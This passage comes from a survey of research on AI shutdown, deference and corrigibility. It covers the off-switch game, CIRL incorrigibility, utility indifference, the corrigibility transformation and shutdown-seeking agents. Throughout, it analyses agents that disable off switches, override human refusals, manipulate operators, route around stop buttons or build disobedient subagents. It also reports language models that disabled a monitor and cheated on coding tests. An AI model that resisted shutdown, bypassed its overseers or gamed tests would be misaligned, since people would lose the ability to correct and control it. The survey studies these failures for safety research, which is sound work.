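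The quantilizer still does worse here than the fallback. Its picks that aren't exploits have a true value of about 0.2 on average, so its overall result is about −1.8. Widening the choice to the top 10% cuts the loss from exploits to 0.2, but the other picks then average −0.2, for a total of about −0.4. In both cases the agent should stop, but it doesn't, because it ranks stopping by the same faulty estimates and a plan that scores 0 does not reach the top 10%. Quantilizing limits the damage from a bad choice, but the agent still needs a separate test of whether to act at all.

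The guarantee also reduces performance, since the quantilizer is designed not to choose the best plan most of the time. The strength of the guarantee depends on the base distribution. If one in 50 of the engineers' plans would lose the data, the bound on the probability of losing it at *q* = 1% is 100 times 2%, or 200%, which rules out nothing.

### Acting by prediction

Some agents do not rank plans. A *decision transformer*, for example, learns from records of past runs, each marked with its total reward. To act, it predicts what an agent would have done in a run that achieved a specified reward.

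Imagine a video game in which a supervisor has a 1% chance of ending the player's run with a score of 0, and the player can disconnect the supervisor's button. An agent that maximises its score should disconnect it at once. Suppose that players did so in 2% of the recorded games, and that high scores were otherwise equally common. Among the high-scoring games, the share in which the player disconnected the button is

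0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.99) ≈ 2.02%.

A predictor that imitates high scorers therefore leaves the button alone about 98% of the time. Disconnecting the button was rare to begin with, and it helps too little to become much more common among high scorers.

The protection depends on disconnecting the button bringing only a small benefit. If the supervisor ended 99% of games instead of 1%, the share would rise to 67%, because most high scores would then come from players who had disconnected the button. Asking for a reward that few runs achieved has a similar effect, since it selects whatever unusual behaviour produced that reward.

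Asking an agent for a high score can also steer it away from a safe fallback. In the migration, a run that stops safely scores 0 and a run that finishes scores 10. Suppose the risk of destroying the data is 10% and the operator asks for a run that scores 10. Every run that scored 10 continued, so the agent predicts continuing, although this is worth −11 on average. The operator's request excludes both the runs that ended in disaster and those that sensibly stopped. This resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the selection favors lucky results rather than lucky estimates. The operator could ask for a score of 0 instead, but would first have to know that stopping was the right choice.

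### Learning without fatal mistakes

The rules so far take the agent's uncertainty as given. An agent that learned more would need its fallback less often, but most learning algorithms work by trying actions, and some actions are unsafe to try.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, describe the *Heaven or Hell* problem, in which an agent has two actions. One leads permanently to a state with a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads permanently to a state with a reward of 0. Nothing distinguishes the actions in advance, so the agent can only guess, and it cannot undo a wrong guess. Any theory of safe learning therefore has to add an assumption.

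The usual assumption is that every mistake is recoverable, for example because someone periodically resets the agent. A less obvious version appears in some definitions of *regret*, which theorists use to measure learning. Regret is the reward an agent has missed compared with some better policy, and these definitions compare the two only from states the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then has no regret, since no action there would earn more. Plaut and colleagues say that Cohen and Hutter's reward guarantee uses this kind of comparison. Their own definition starts the agent and a mentor in the same state and lets them act separately, so an agent that chose Hell while the mentor chose Heaven has a regret of almost 1 per step.

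Their agent can ask the mentor at any step, and the mentor shows what it would do. The agent otherwise follows a standard learning algorithm:

1. The algorithm proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent finds the most similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor took that same action.
3. If the two states are close enough, the agent takes the action.
4. If not, it asks, does what the mentor does, and remembers the answer.

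The key assumption, *local generalization*, is that advice carries over between similar states. Using the mentor's advice from another state may reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe, but by no more than a constant times the distance between the two states. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) considered only how to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues later showed that an agent that avoids catastrophe well enough also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

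A one-in-a-million chance of disaster per step adds up to a 63% chance over a million steps, so a small average risk per step is not enough. The agent's total extra risk over the whole run has to shrink as runs get longer, which the agent achieves by requiring closer matches in longer runs.

The theorem states that both the regret per step and the rate of asking fall towards zero as runs get longer. The agent eventually performs almost as well as the mentor while asking for help less often. The result requires neither resets nor a perfect mentor, but it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor it has.

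The agent's need for help can decline very slowly. If *n* numbers describe each state and a run lasts *T* steps, the bounds on total regret and total requests for help grow roughly as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), which is only slightly slower than *T* when *n* is large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent would ask for help in about 3% of a million steps in a one-dimensional world and about 53% in a ten-dimensional one. A language-model agent's situation has far more than ten dimensions. The agent must also see the whole state and measure similarity perfectly. Two migrations that differ by one gigabyte look alike, but if that gigabyte fills the disk, advice given for one could ruin the other. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use.

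### Committing or abstaining without a mentor

A mentor may be unavailable or may not answer in time. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, analyse an agent that chooses in each round between following a trained policy, which they call *committing*, and *abstaining* for a reward of 0. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. If the agent abstains, it doesn't learn what committing would have done.

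Heaven or Hell shows that some other assumption is needed when there is no mentor, and Liaw and Plaut make several. They represent a typical training situation as a single point and use distance from it to measure how far out-of-distribution a new situation is. They assume that committing is worthwhile at that point, that the reward for committing changes with distance at no more than a known rate *L*, that situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, and that abstaining is always safe.

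Two results show that an agent needs caution, but that caution cannot always keep regret low. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough that the average distance is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round, as many standard algorithms do, can have infinite expected regret from that round alone. But if every situation in a run of *T* rounds lies at distance *T*, committing might earn 1 each time, or it might lose *LT* − 1, and the agent cannot tell which without trying. One attempt may lose as much as a whole run could gain, while never trying may forgo a gain of 1 in every round, so no algorithm does well in both cases.

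Liaw and Plaut's algorithm falls between these extremes. It draws a trusted region of radius ln *T* around the training point and divides it into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the region. Inside, it commits unless its results in that cell show, with high confidence, that committing does harm. The pessimistic rule, by contrast, would abstain in a cell until it had evidence of safety, and so would never collect any.

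With this algorithm, the regret per round falls towards zero in the very long run for any fixed distribution of situations. For one-dimensional situations and a million rounds, the main term of the regret bound, without its constants, is about 1.9 million, while an agent that always abstained would miss at most 1 million. The bound also worsens rapidly as the number of dimensions grows.

The treatment of catastrophe is more troubling. The trusted region expands with *T* because a longer run can absorb larger losses. Any given loss therefore becomes acceptable if the run is long enough, even though a good average over a million other jobs doesn't help a company that has lost its database. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge this problem and suggest modelling catastrophes as traps that the agent can never leave.

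### Asking for help in CoinRun

Both theorems assume that the agent can tell how unfamiliar a situation is. Experiments with CoinRun, a simple platform game, suggest that this is the hard part. The player has to reach a coin while avoiding gaps and monsters. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, and the trained agent collects it about 95% of the time. When researchers move the coin elsewhere, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall, because it has learned to reach the wall, which matched the intended goal only in training.

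*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a fix for this particular fault. Agents that trained with the coin placed anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to pursue it wherever it was. But designers can vary only what they expect to change, so it would be useful if an agent could notice unexpected changes and ask about them.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent trained in the original game that could request single moves from an expert agent trained with moved coins. The paper compared several ways of deciding when to ask, each over 1,000 levels. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next move, for example by asking when its most likely move had a low probability. All five did better than playing without help. However, the agent mostly asked once it had reached the wall, where it used to find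 the coin, and rarely when it passed the coin on the way.

Two further methods used an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an observation is compared with those seen in training. The detector did better than the uncertainty methods when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen, but only about as well as asking for help at random with a fixed probability at every step. Random asking clearly beat all five uncertainty methods. Trinh and colleagues suspect this was because it spread requests over the whole level, so some help came before the agent had gone wrong.

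To see how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two rules for asking for help directly on the levels with moved coins, which would not be possible in real use. Both far outperformed the other methods. With the rule that used the screen image, the agent asked 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it was not. With the rule that used only the agent's internal representation, it asked less often with a coin in view (6.1%) than without one (13.4%), and tended to ask near ledges. This suggests that the agent had no internal representation of the coin, whose position had never mattered in training because running right was always enough. A detector that relies on the agent's internal representation cannot detect changes in something the agent does not represent.

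Plaut describes newer results from 2026 with a stricter arrangement, in which the mentor keeps control for the rest of the level after the agent's first request. In the baseline, a random draw at the start of each level determined whether the agent would ask. Two simple methods did best. In one, the agent asked when its most likely move had a low probability, and in the other, it asked with a fixed probability at each step. More elaborate methods, including the anomaly detectors, did not beat the baseline. Plaut hypothesizes that a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those the detectors were designed for.

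Asking for help with a fixed probability at each step directs help towards long levels. If that probability is 1%, an agent that reaches the coin in 50 steps has a 39% chance of having asked at least once, and one still playing after 500 steps has a more than 99% chance. In CoinRun, a long level is a good sign that the agent is stuck at the wall, so this amounts to asking for help after working for a while without success.

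Plaut notes that this works only because reaching the wall is harmless. If the migrating agent had been about to erase the wrong database at its fifth command, the same rule would have made it ask for help in time in only about 5% of runs. He suggests changing the game so that the agent dies when it reaches the wrong goal, which would test whether a method can detect trouble before the agent acts.

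CoinRun might also be unusual. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, including grid mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. The agent had to learn when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, without encountering the expert or the test tasks during training. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of rules trained directly on the test tasks.

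That comparison also addressed how to choose a threshold for asking before anyone has seen the new situations. Danesh and colleagues trained a weakened copy of the agent on a small number of tasks, had the full agent act as the expert, and measured which rule for asking worked best between the two. This was a useful substitute for the real test. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to the simple kinds of rule that the methods considered, not to errors in choosing among them.

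## Leaving the decision to a human

The agents in the CoinRun experiments asked for help because researchers had given them a rule for when to ask. An agent can also ask because it calculates that asking is better than either acting or stopping. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot that has an action in mind and can choose between three options:

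- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. The human then gets a utility of *U*.
- It can switch itself off, for a utility of 0.
- It can tell the human what it plans to do and wait. The human either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0.

In the off-switch game, the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, *U*, but it does not know what *U* is. The human cannot write down all of *U* correctly, but she can tell whether a particular action is good for her. Her order to stop is therefore evidence about the robot's goal, whereas in the shutdown problem such an order is an obstacle to the agent's goal.

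### Why waiting pays

Suppose the human knows *U* and acts on it. She lets the robot go ahead when *U* is positive and switches it off when *U* is negative, so waiting yields whichever is greater, *U* or 0. That is never less than *U* and never less than 0, so the same holds for the averages:

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative.

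Let *g* be the expected gain, the sum of the good outcomes weighted by their probabilities, and let *h* be the expected harm, the same sum for the bad outcomes. Acting is worth *g* − *h*, waiting is worth *g*, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is therefore better than acting by *h*, the harm that the human prevents.

The same calculation applies to the migrating agent, although it is unsure about the servers rather than about anyone's preferences. At a 2% risk of destroying the data, *g* is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8 and *h* is 0.02 × 200 = 4. If the human is perfectly informed and asking lowers the expected value by 1, asking has an expected value of 8.8, compared with 5.8 for going on and 0 for stopping, so the agent should ask.

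At a risk of *p*, asking is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 1 and going on is worth 10 − 210*p*. Asking is better than going on when *p* is above 0.5%, and better than stopping when *p* is below 90%. Without the option to ask, the agent would go on at any risk up to 4.8%. This agent maximises expected utility, and it chooses a fallback over a wide range of risks because it is uncertain.

In the original game, waiting does no harm. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) notes that the main result needs this assumption, as Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022. If waiting does some harm, the agent asks only when the expected harm of going ahead without asking is greater. The migrating agent therefore goes ahead without asking when the risk is below 0.5%, and its designers would agree, because asking would do more harm than it prevents.

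The human's answer must also depend on *U*. If she approved half of all proposals at random, waiting would be worth half of 5.8, less than going on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a human to lightning, which might also switch the robot off but gives it no evidence of whether its plan was good.

### When the human errs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that whether a robot should defer to a human depends on the balance between the robot's uncertainty and the human's tendency to make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not give the child an off switch, because it is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of whether something has gone wrong.

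The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. The table shows how many mistakes the human can make at a 2% risk before the migrating agent does better by continuing without asking.

| The human's mistakes | Asking is worthwhile until she does this in |
|---|---|
| Vetoes safe migrations | 31% of safe cases |
| Approves dangerous migrations | 75% of dangerous cases |
| Both, at the same rate | 22% of all cases |

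The agent can therefore gain from asking a human who misses most of the dangers, but not from asking one who catches them all and also vetoes a third of the safe migrations. Safe migrations are 49 times as common as dangerous ones, so even a modest rate of needless vetoes can cancel the benefit of asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Her chance of approving an action is 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/*β*)), where *U* is the action's value to her and a larger *β* means more mistakes. With *β* at 20, she would approve a safe migration 62% of the time and almost never approve a disastrous one. The expected value of asking her is about 5.1, so the agent proceeds without asking her.

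If the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

*σ*² × (average slope of her approval curve) − |*μ*| × (chance that she overrules the robot).

The slope measures how strongly her approval responds to *U*. The first term is therefore large when the robot is uncertain and she is a good judge. The second term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any distribution of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

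*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which a small error rate in a human's answers makes acting without asking the better choice. An assistant called Rob can book Alice an expensive hotel or ask her first. Rob believes that her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90, so *g* is 40.5 and *h* is 0.5. Booking is worth 40, and asking is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is reliable. If her answer misrepresents her preference with probability *ε*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*ε*, so Rob should book without asking once *ε* exceeds about 1.2%.

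If asking took no time or effort, the migrating agent could tolerate a human error rate of up to 29%. This limit is higher than Rob's, even though the agent is 98% sure that its plan is good and Rob is only 90% sure, because lost data would do far more harm relative to the possible gain than a disappointing hotel. The limit in both cases is *h*/(*g* + *h*). But for any error rate above zero, an agent that is confident enough will not ask.

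There may not be a single utility function *U* for the agent to learn. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's reply as a message from someone with private information, and notes that earlier analyses considered only one utility function. An operator who cares about both uptime and data, but cannot say how to trade one against the other, might answer the same question differently on different days.

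### When the agent is sure

An agent that is certain of *U* gains nothing by waiting. If *U* is positive and the human vetoes the action with probability *v*, waiting is worth *vU* less than acting, so it is at best equally good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that such an agent has a reason not to wait unless the human is perfectly rational. Any penalty for asking makes acting better than asking. For example, a migrating agent that is certain of success values asking at 9 and continuing at 10.

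Certainty is harmless when the agent is right, but an agent can also become certain without consulting the human. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about *U*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources, the robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Suppose the migrating agent can study the company's records at a penalty of 0.5 and believes they are as reliable as a human's answer. It then values reading the records at 9.3 and asking at 8.8, so it would choose the records, and nobody would be in a position to notice if it misread them.

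Designers could make an agent more uncertain about what people want, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a robot that receives a noisy signal of what a customer wants. The robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches what the signal justifies. More uncertainty than that strengthens its incentive to wait but lowers the value, and the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

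### When the agent's model is wrong

The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs about what people want are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines agents whose programmers have made a mistake. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which an agent tries to satisfy preferences that it has to infer from human behaviour.)

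In his example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 to half of all people and −50 to the other half, and only the human knows which half she belongs to. One agent in ten has a sign error in its reward function, so it calculates the risky action's two possible values as 2 and 54. It concludes that a well-informed human would always recommend the risky action, so it treats any other recommendation as a mistake and takes the risky action whatever she says.

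This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. Even if every other case earned the maximum of 2, the average would be 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6. An off switch that the agent may ignore does not help, because the faulty agent prefers continuing over shutting down in both cases.

The result improves if a hard-coded rule shuts the agent down on command. The human can then recommend the safe action and shut down any agent that starts on the risky one. Nine agents in ten earn 1 and the faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But if a route to the goal avoids the point where the shutdown command works, the faulty agent takes it and the average is negative again.

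Carey says that a wrong prior would cause the same problems as a wrong reward function. Suppose the migrating agent's operators need to keep the old database for an audit, but the agent's prior gives this zero probability. If the operators refuse to let the agent delete the database, their refusal can't raise that probability. The agent must attribute the refusal to something else, perhaps a typing error, and may then delete the database anyway.

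People need a shutdown button most when other precautions have failed, so Carey argues that it should depend on one small verified module rather than on the agent's entire prior. His argument also applies to faults less drastic than a sign error, as long as the agent's model excludes the truth. An agent could guard against this by considering more possibilities, although considering all of them is computationally infeasible. It could also follow the human's recommendations at first and check whether its model predicts them. Carey warns that an agent able to handle only some kinds of error will still resist correction of the others.

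A wrong model of the human can do similar damage. Carey and Everitt describe an agent whose operator wants one of three actions. An agent that leaves her alone and does as she says earns 2/3 on average. The agent can instead manipulate her, which distorts her reports, and then infer what she wants from the distorted report. This does slightly better if the agent understands the distortion, but earns −2/3 if its model of the distortion is wrong.

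### When each side knows something

In the original game, the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption in their *File Deletion Game*. An agent has code for deleting files, which suits either the old or the new version of the human's operating system. Only the agent knows which version the code suits, and only the human knows which version she runs. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

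| | Old-version code | New-version code |
|---|---|---|
| Human runs the old version | 3 | −5 |
| Human runs the new version | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which version of the code it has. She does best to refuse if she is running the old version, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approve if she is running the new one, where it is worth 2. This gives an overall average of 1. The agent can raise the average to 1.75, the best possible, by running old-version code without asking and asking only about new-version code. So the agent should sometimes act without asking her, even though they have the same goal and she is perfectly rational.

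This failure is milder than Carey's. When the agent bypasses the human, the worst result is −1, and she is better off on average. But the agent is no longer guaranteed to wait for her. If its utilities were also wrong, she could not correct it when it bypassed her.

The agent could instead tell her which code it has. She would then approve only the two combinations with positive values, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best plans. But a partial improvement in communication can make the agent defer less. In one of their constructions, adding a single message to those the agent can send changes its behavior from always waiting to almost never waiting.

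Giving the human more information can also make the agent defer to her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks when the human sees only the first digit of her version number. When she sees the whole number, under the best plan the agent runs one type of code without asking, and their average result rises from 1 to 4/3.

### Listening without obeying

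In the off-switch game, an agent that waits learns the human's answer and gives up the power to act against it. Neth points out that an agent may want to learn the answer without giving up that power.

Suppose Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time. Following her answer is worth about 39.7 to Rob, slightly less than the 40 from booking at once. If Rob could hear her answer and then choose freely, it would book either way. After a refusal, the probability that she dislikes the hotel is about 84%. But a hotel she likes has an average value of 45 and one she dislikes has an average value of −5, so booking despite her refusal is still worth about 2.8. The migrating agent would respect a refusal from an equally reliable human, because the refusal would raise its estimate of the risk from 2% to 50%.

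Some agents may not want a human's input. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation if the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs by the rules of probability. Neth argues that real agents may fail both conditions. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact updating is also too hard to compute in general, and an agent that allows for mistakes in its own updating can have reason to refuse free information. Departing from expected-utility maximisation can therefore make an agent defer less.

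One reply to Neth is that an agent should not defer to people who are probably mistaken. He agrees that refusing to defer can be rational if the agent has a reasonable prior. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from having to specify human preferences correctly, and a good prior over those preferences is presumably just as hard to specify. He also rejects the reply that failures to defer would be rare, since people often misreport what they want and a single irreversible action could be catastrophic. His argument shows that deference is not guaranteed, but it does not establish how often real agents would fail to defer.

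### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt approach the problem from the other end. They ask what an agent's behaviour must be like for the human to come out no worse than neutral, whatever the agent's reasons for behaving that way. They call an agent *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

1. Obedience: if the human requests shutdown, the agent and its subagents certainly shut down. This must also hold in situations where she would not in fact have asked.
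2. Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, shutting down has a higher expected utility than letting it continue.
3. Caution: if the agent were shut down, the human's expected utility would be at least 0.

Together these guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. When shutdown is better for her, a vigilant human requests it and an obedient agent complies. Otherwise, the agent's behaviour is at least as good for her as shutdown. Her expected utility is therefore at least as high as if the agent always shut down, which by caution is at least 0.

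Without the caution condition, an agent could escape shutdown by making itself indispensable. For example, when the migrating agent has no snapshot and the risk is 20%, going on (−32) is better than stopping midway (−50), so a vigilant human lets it continue. The agent never disobeys, so the first two conditions are met, but the company still has an expected loss of 32. If stopping were harmless, the human would stop the agent and the company would lose nothing.

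An agent might instead work out for itself when to shut down. Carey and Everitt call this *shutdown alignment*. With caution, it gives the same guarantee, but the human has less control. In their example, a chatbot could manipulate its user, infer what he really wants, and do the opposite of what he says, while still shutting down whenever that is best for him. If he came to value having his instructions followed, the chatbot would still ignore them. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance are exactly what an agent needs to avoid obstructing people whose values change, as long as the change does not make them less vigilant.

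The guarantee has limits. An agent that does nothing except shut down harmlessly would satisfy it. The conditions also permit some manipulation if the agent does enough good to compensate. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

The main difficulty is putting the conditions into practice. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm that maximises reward subject to all three, but vigilance and caution are defined in terms of the human's true utility function. If designers had that function, they could tell the agent to maximise it. They can approximate caution without the function by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. For vigilance, they might train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, or have other AI systems debate those plans, but nobody has shown that such methods achieve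 the certainty the proof requires.

A vigilant operator also has to do more than inspect carefully. Suppose a migration has a 10% risk of destroying the data, and the operator's inspection detects half of the dangerous cases and raises no false alarms. If she approves every migration that passes, the average result is 0.9 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −1. A migration that passes still has a risk of about 5.3%, which is above the 4.8% threshold, so a vigilant operator would stop it too.

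## Preferences designed to make shutdown neutral or attractive

An agent in the off-switch game has no reason to wait for a human once it is sure of its plan. Other proposals give the agent preferences about shutdown, so that it would accept an order to stop even when it is certain that stopping is a mistake. Designers can compensate the agent for shutdown, make shutdown its goal, give it no preference about when it is shut down, or rank obedience above everything else.

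### Compensating the agent for shutdown

When the migrating agent puts the risk to the data at 2%, continuing is worth 5.8 and a safe stop is worth 0, so it gains by blocking the button. *Utility indifference* removes this gain by adding a correction to the utility of shutdown. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, trace the method to Soares and colleagues, who drew on work by Stuart Armstrong. For each action that the agent might take before anyone presses the button, the correction is

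(expected utility if nobody presses) − (expected utility if somebody does).

Here the correction is 5.8 − 0 = 5.8. The agent gets 5.8 whether it continues or shuts down, so it would waste any effort it spent on making a button press less likely. The correction has to change with what the agent expects to gain by continuing. If it stayed at 5.8 when an opportunity worth 100 came up, the agent would again have a reason to block the button.

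An indifferent agent does not mind a press, but it also has no reason to prepare for one. It compares plans as if nobody would ever press the button, which affects several of its choices:

- **Preparation.** In the earlier example, the snapshot was worth taking at a 5% chance of a forced stop. If only the button can force a stop, the correction makes up for the damage in either case, so the agent skips the snapshot. This saves the agent 1 but leaves the company 1.4 worse off on average.
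- **Routes around the button.** Suppose the quickest way to copy the tables uses a network that stop orders cannot reach, and this saves 0.1. The agent takes that route, although it is not trying to escape the button.
- **Subagents.** A subagent that obeys stop orders takes slightly more work to build than one that ignores them, so the agent builds the simpler one. Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that both utility indifference and their own proposal face a problem with subagents.

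A poorly defined correction can also make the agent prefer a risky plan. Suppose one plan is safe and worth 9. Another plan earns 10 in 10% of runs. In the other 90% it would destroy the data, but an alarm always prompts the operators to press the button in time, for a utility of 0. The risky plan's expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1. But it earns 10 whenever nobody presses the button, so the correction raises the value of shutdown to 10, and the agent prefers the risky plan. Designers can avoid this by basing the correction on what would have happened in the same circumstances without a press. Each run that ends in shutdown then counts as −200, and the agent chooses the safe plan.

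### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a related method that also covers changes to an agent's goal. An agent is *corrigible* if it does not try to avoid such changes, and Hudson treats shutdown as one of them. The method converts an existing goal into a corrigible one:

1. Designers give the agent a way to refuse any shutdown order or other update at no cost.
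2. For each action, the agent predicts how well it would achieve the original goal if it took that action and refused all updates.
3. The agent receives that predicted value as its reward when it selects the action, whether or not it refuses updates. It gets a small bonus if it accepts them.

The agent optimizes only the reward for its current choice, so it has no reason to protect its goal for the sake of later rewards. It can still plan ahead, because the prediction in step 2 covers the long term.

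In Hudson's example, an agent in a grid must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile sometimes triggers a shutdown request, which the agent can prevent by taking a detour to push a button. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour subtracts 2, the chance of a request is 50%, and the bonus is 0.1.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight and refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
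| Go straight and accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Push the button first and refuse shutdown | 8 | 8 |
| Push the button first and accept shutdown | 8 | 8.1 |

Under the transformed goal, the agent goes straight to the target and accepts shutdown if requested. The option to refuse is necessary even though the agent never uses it. Without that option, the predictions for the two routes would be 5 and 8, so the agent would make the detour.

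Hudson proves that the method works for any goal that does not include the agent's persistence as an end in itself. Until someone sends an update, the agent performs as well as it would have with the original goal. It also lets people interrupt an action partway through.

The agent still has no reason to avoid blocking updates as a side effect. If the button lay on a shortcut worth 11, the agent would take the shortcut and disable the requests. Hudson notes that the method does not discourage the agent from blocking updates when it loses nothing by doing so, so designers need to ensure that blocking them always leaves the agent worse off. The agent would also skip the snapshot, since it makes predictions as if it will refuse every order to stop. To change this, designers would have to make a clean stop part of the original goal.

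Hudson extends the free refusal to updates to subagents and adds a penalty for creating any agent that is not corrigible. The penalty is larger than any possible difference in value between actions, so no advantage can outweigh it. This assumes that designers can list the actions that create such agents. The migrating agent might create one by scheduling a script, an action designers could easily leave off the list.

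Hudson tested the method in two small grid games. In one, two kinds of tile could send shutdown signals, and the agent was supposed to disable only the unauthorised kind. Agents trained with the transformation usually did so. Agents trained in the standard way almost never did, and neither extra rewards for accepting updates nor a hard-coded rule to accept them solved the problem. In the other game, the agent collected fruit, and a supervisor could correct it for picking unripe fruit. A large reward for accepting corrections worked about as well overall as the transformation, but agents with that reward often ignored ripe fruit to seek corrections.

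The August 2026 version of the paper also reports a test on three language models, which were given coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their stated goal was to pass the tests and they knew that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated in about 92% of cases, as expected, because the transformation leaves the original goal in place. The result shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal. Hudson leaves it to further experiments to determine whether training would give them such a goal.

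### Shutdown as the goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. The agent cannot easily shut itself down, but people agree to do it once the agent has finished its work, so working is its best way to reach the goal. If it turns out to be more capable than its designers expected, it can use its extra abilities to shut itself down, whereas agents with most other goals might use them to stay on.

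Shutdown is also easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing. Designers could define it, for example, as the agent's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and reward the agent in training whenever it shuts down. Once it has shut down, the agent cannot keep trying to make sure that it succeeded, whereas an agent with the goal of making at least a thousand paperclips might make a million because it can never be quite certain that it has reached its target.

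Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers both this arrangement and one in which useful work is a separate, second-best objective. Suppose shutdown is worth 100 to the agent and a completed migration is worth 10. An attempt to shut itself down succeeds with probability *r* and takes time that reduces the migration's value by 1. The attempt is worth 100*r* + 9(1 − *r*), which is more than 10 if *r* is above 1/91, or about 1.1%. Once a few failures convince the agent that *r* is lower than that, it should turn to the migration.

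How long the agent keeps trying to achieve shutdown depends on how much more it values shutdown than its other objective. If shutdown were worth 1,000, the agent would keep trying until its chance of success fell to about 0.1%. If shutdown took absolute priority, the agent would keep trying as long as it had any chance, and might never do any work. Conitzer expects that designers can set the values so that the agent soon gives up, but acknowledges that today's language models might waste a lot of effort under a simple version of the scheme.

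### Objections to shutdown-seeking agents

An agent whose only goal is to be off may be indifferent to how that happens. The migrating agent could turn itself off by crashing the company's servers, and Conitzer gives the extreme example of an AI that blows up the world. Designers can ask for a quick and graceful shutdown, but "graceful" is hard to define precisely. They also have to decide whether the goal is to press the button or to be off. An agent with the first goal might disconnect the button and press it repeatedly, while one with the second might find a destructive way to turn itself off. Conitzer suggests making the goal to press the button and thereby shut down.

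The agent might also delay shutdown while it makes large changes in the world to ensure that the attempt succeeds. Goldstein and Robinson reply that an agent that tried to overpower people first would risk being stopped, so a straightforward attempt would usually be more reliable. This is plausible if the agent has a straightforward way to shut down, but less so if its designers have made shutdown difficult in order to get useful work from it. Conitzer adds that a language model trained to complete every objective might postpone shutdown until it had finished the second-best objective, even if instructed to shut down quickly.

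Soares and colleagues' main objection was that such an agent would manipulate people into pressing its shutdown button. Goldstein and Robinson separate the concern that this manipulation might harm people from the concern that people might shut the agent down too often for it to be useful. They answer that designers can learn from each failure, because the agent ends up switched off. If an agent that should produce cute animal pictures produces disturbing ones to get shut down, designers can change its rewards and start again. They could also respond to misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which leaves the agent running with too little computing power to do anything further, so that ordinary work becomes the quicker way to reach shutdown.

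This answer works well for disturbing pictures, but if the migrating agent destroys the database to get attention, switching it off does not restore the data. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest using shutdown-seeking agents only to test the development process, then deploying agents with other goals. Users would be safe from this kind of manipulation, but the deployed agents would no longer shut themselves down if they became dangerously capable.

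Conitzer also imagines an AI that works well for years, so that people come to depend on it, before it manages to shut itself down. People could return to an older version, but if the AI shut itself down using a widely published discovery, the older version might be able to use that discovery too. The ways of shutting down should therefore be ones that an agent finds either immediately or never.

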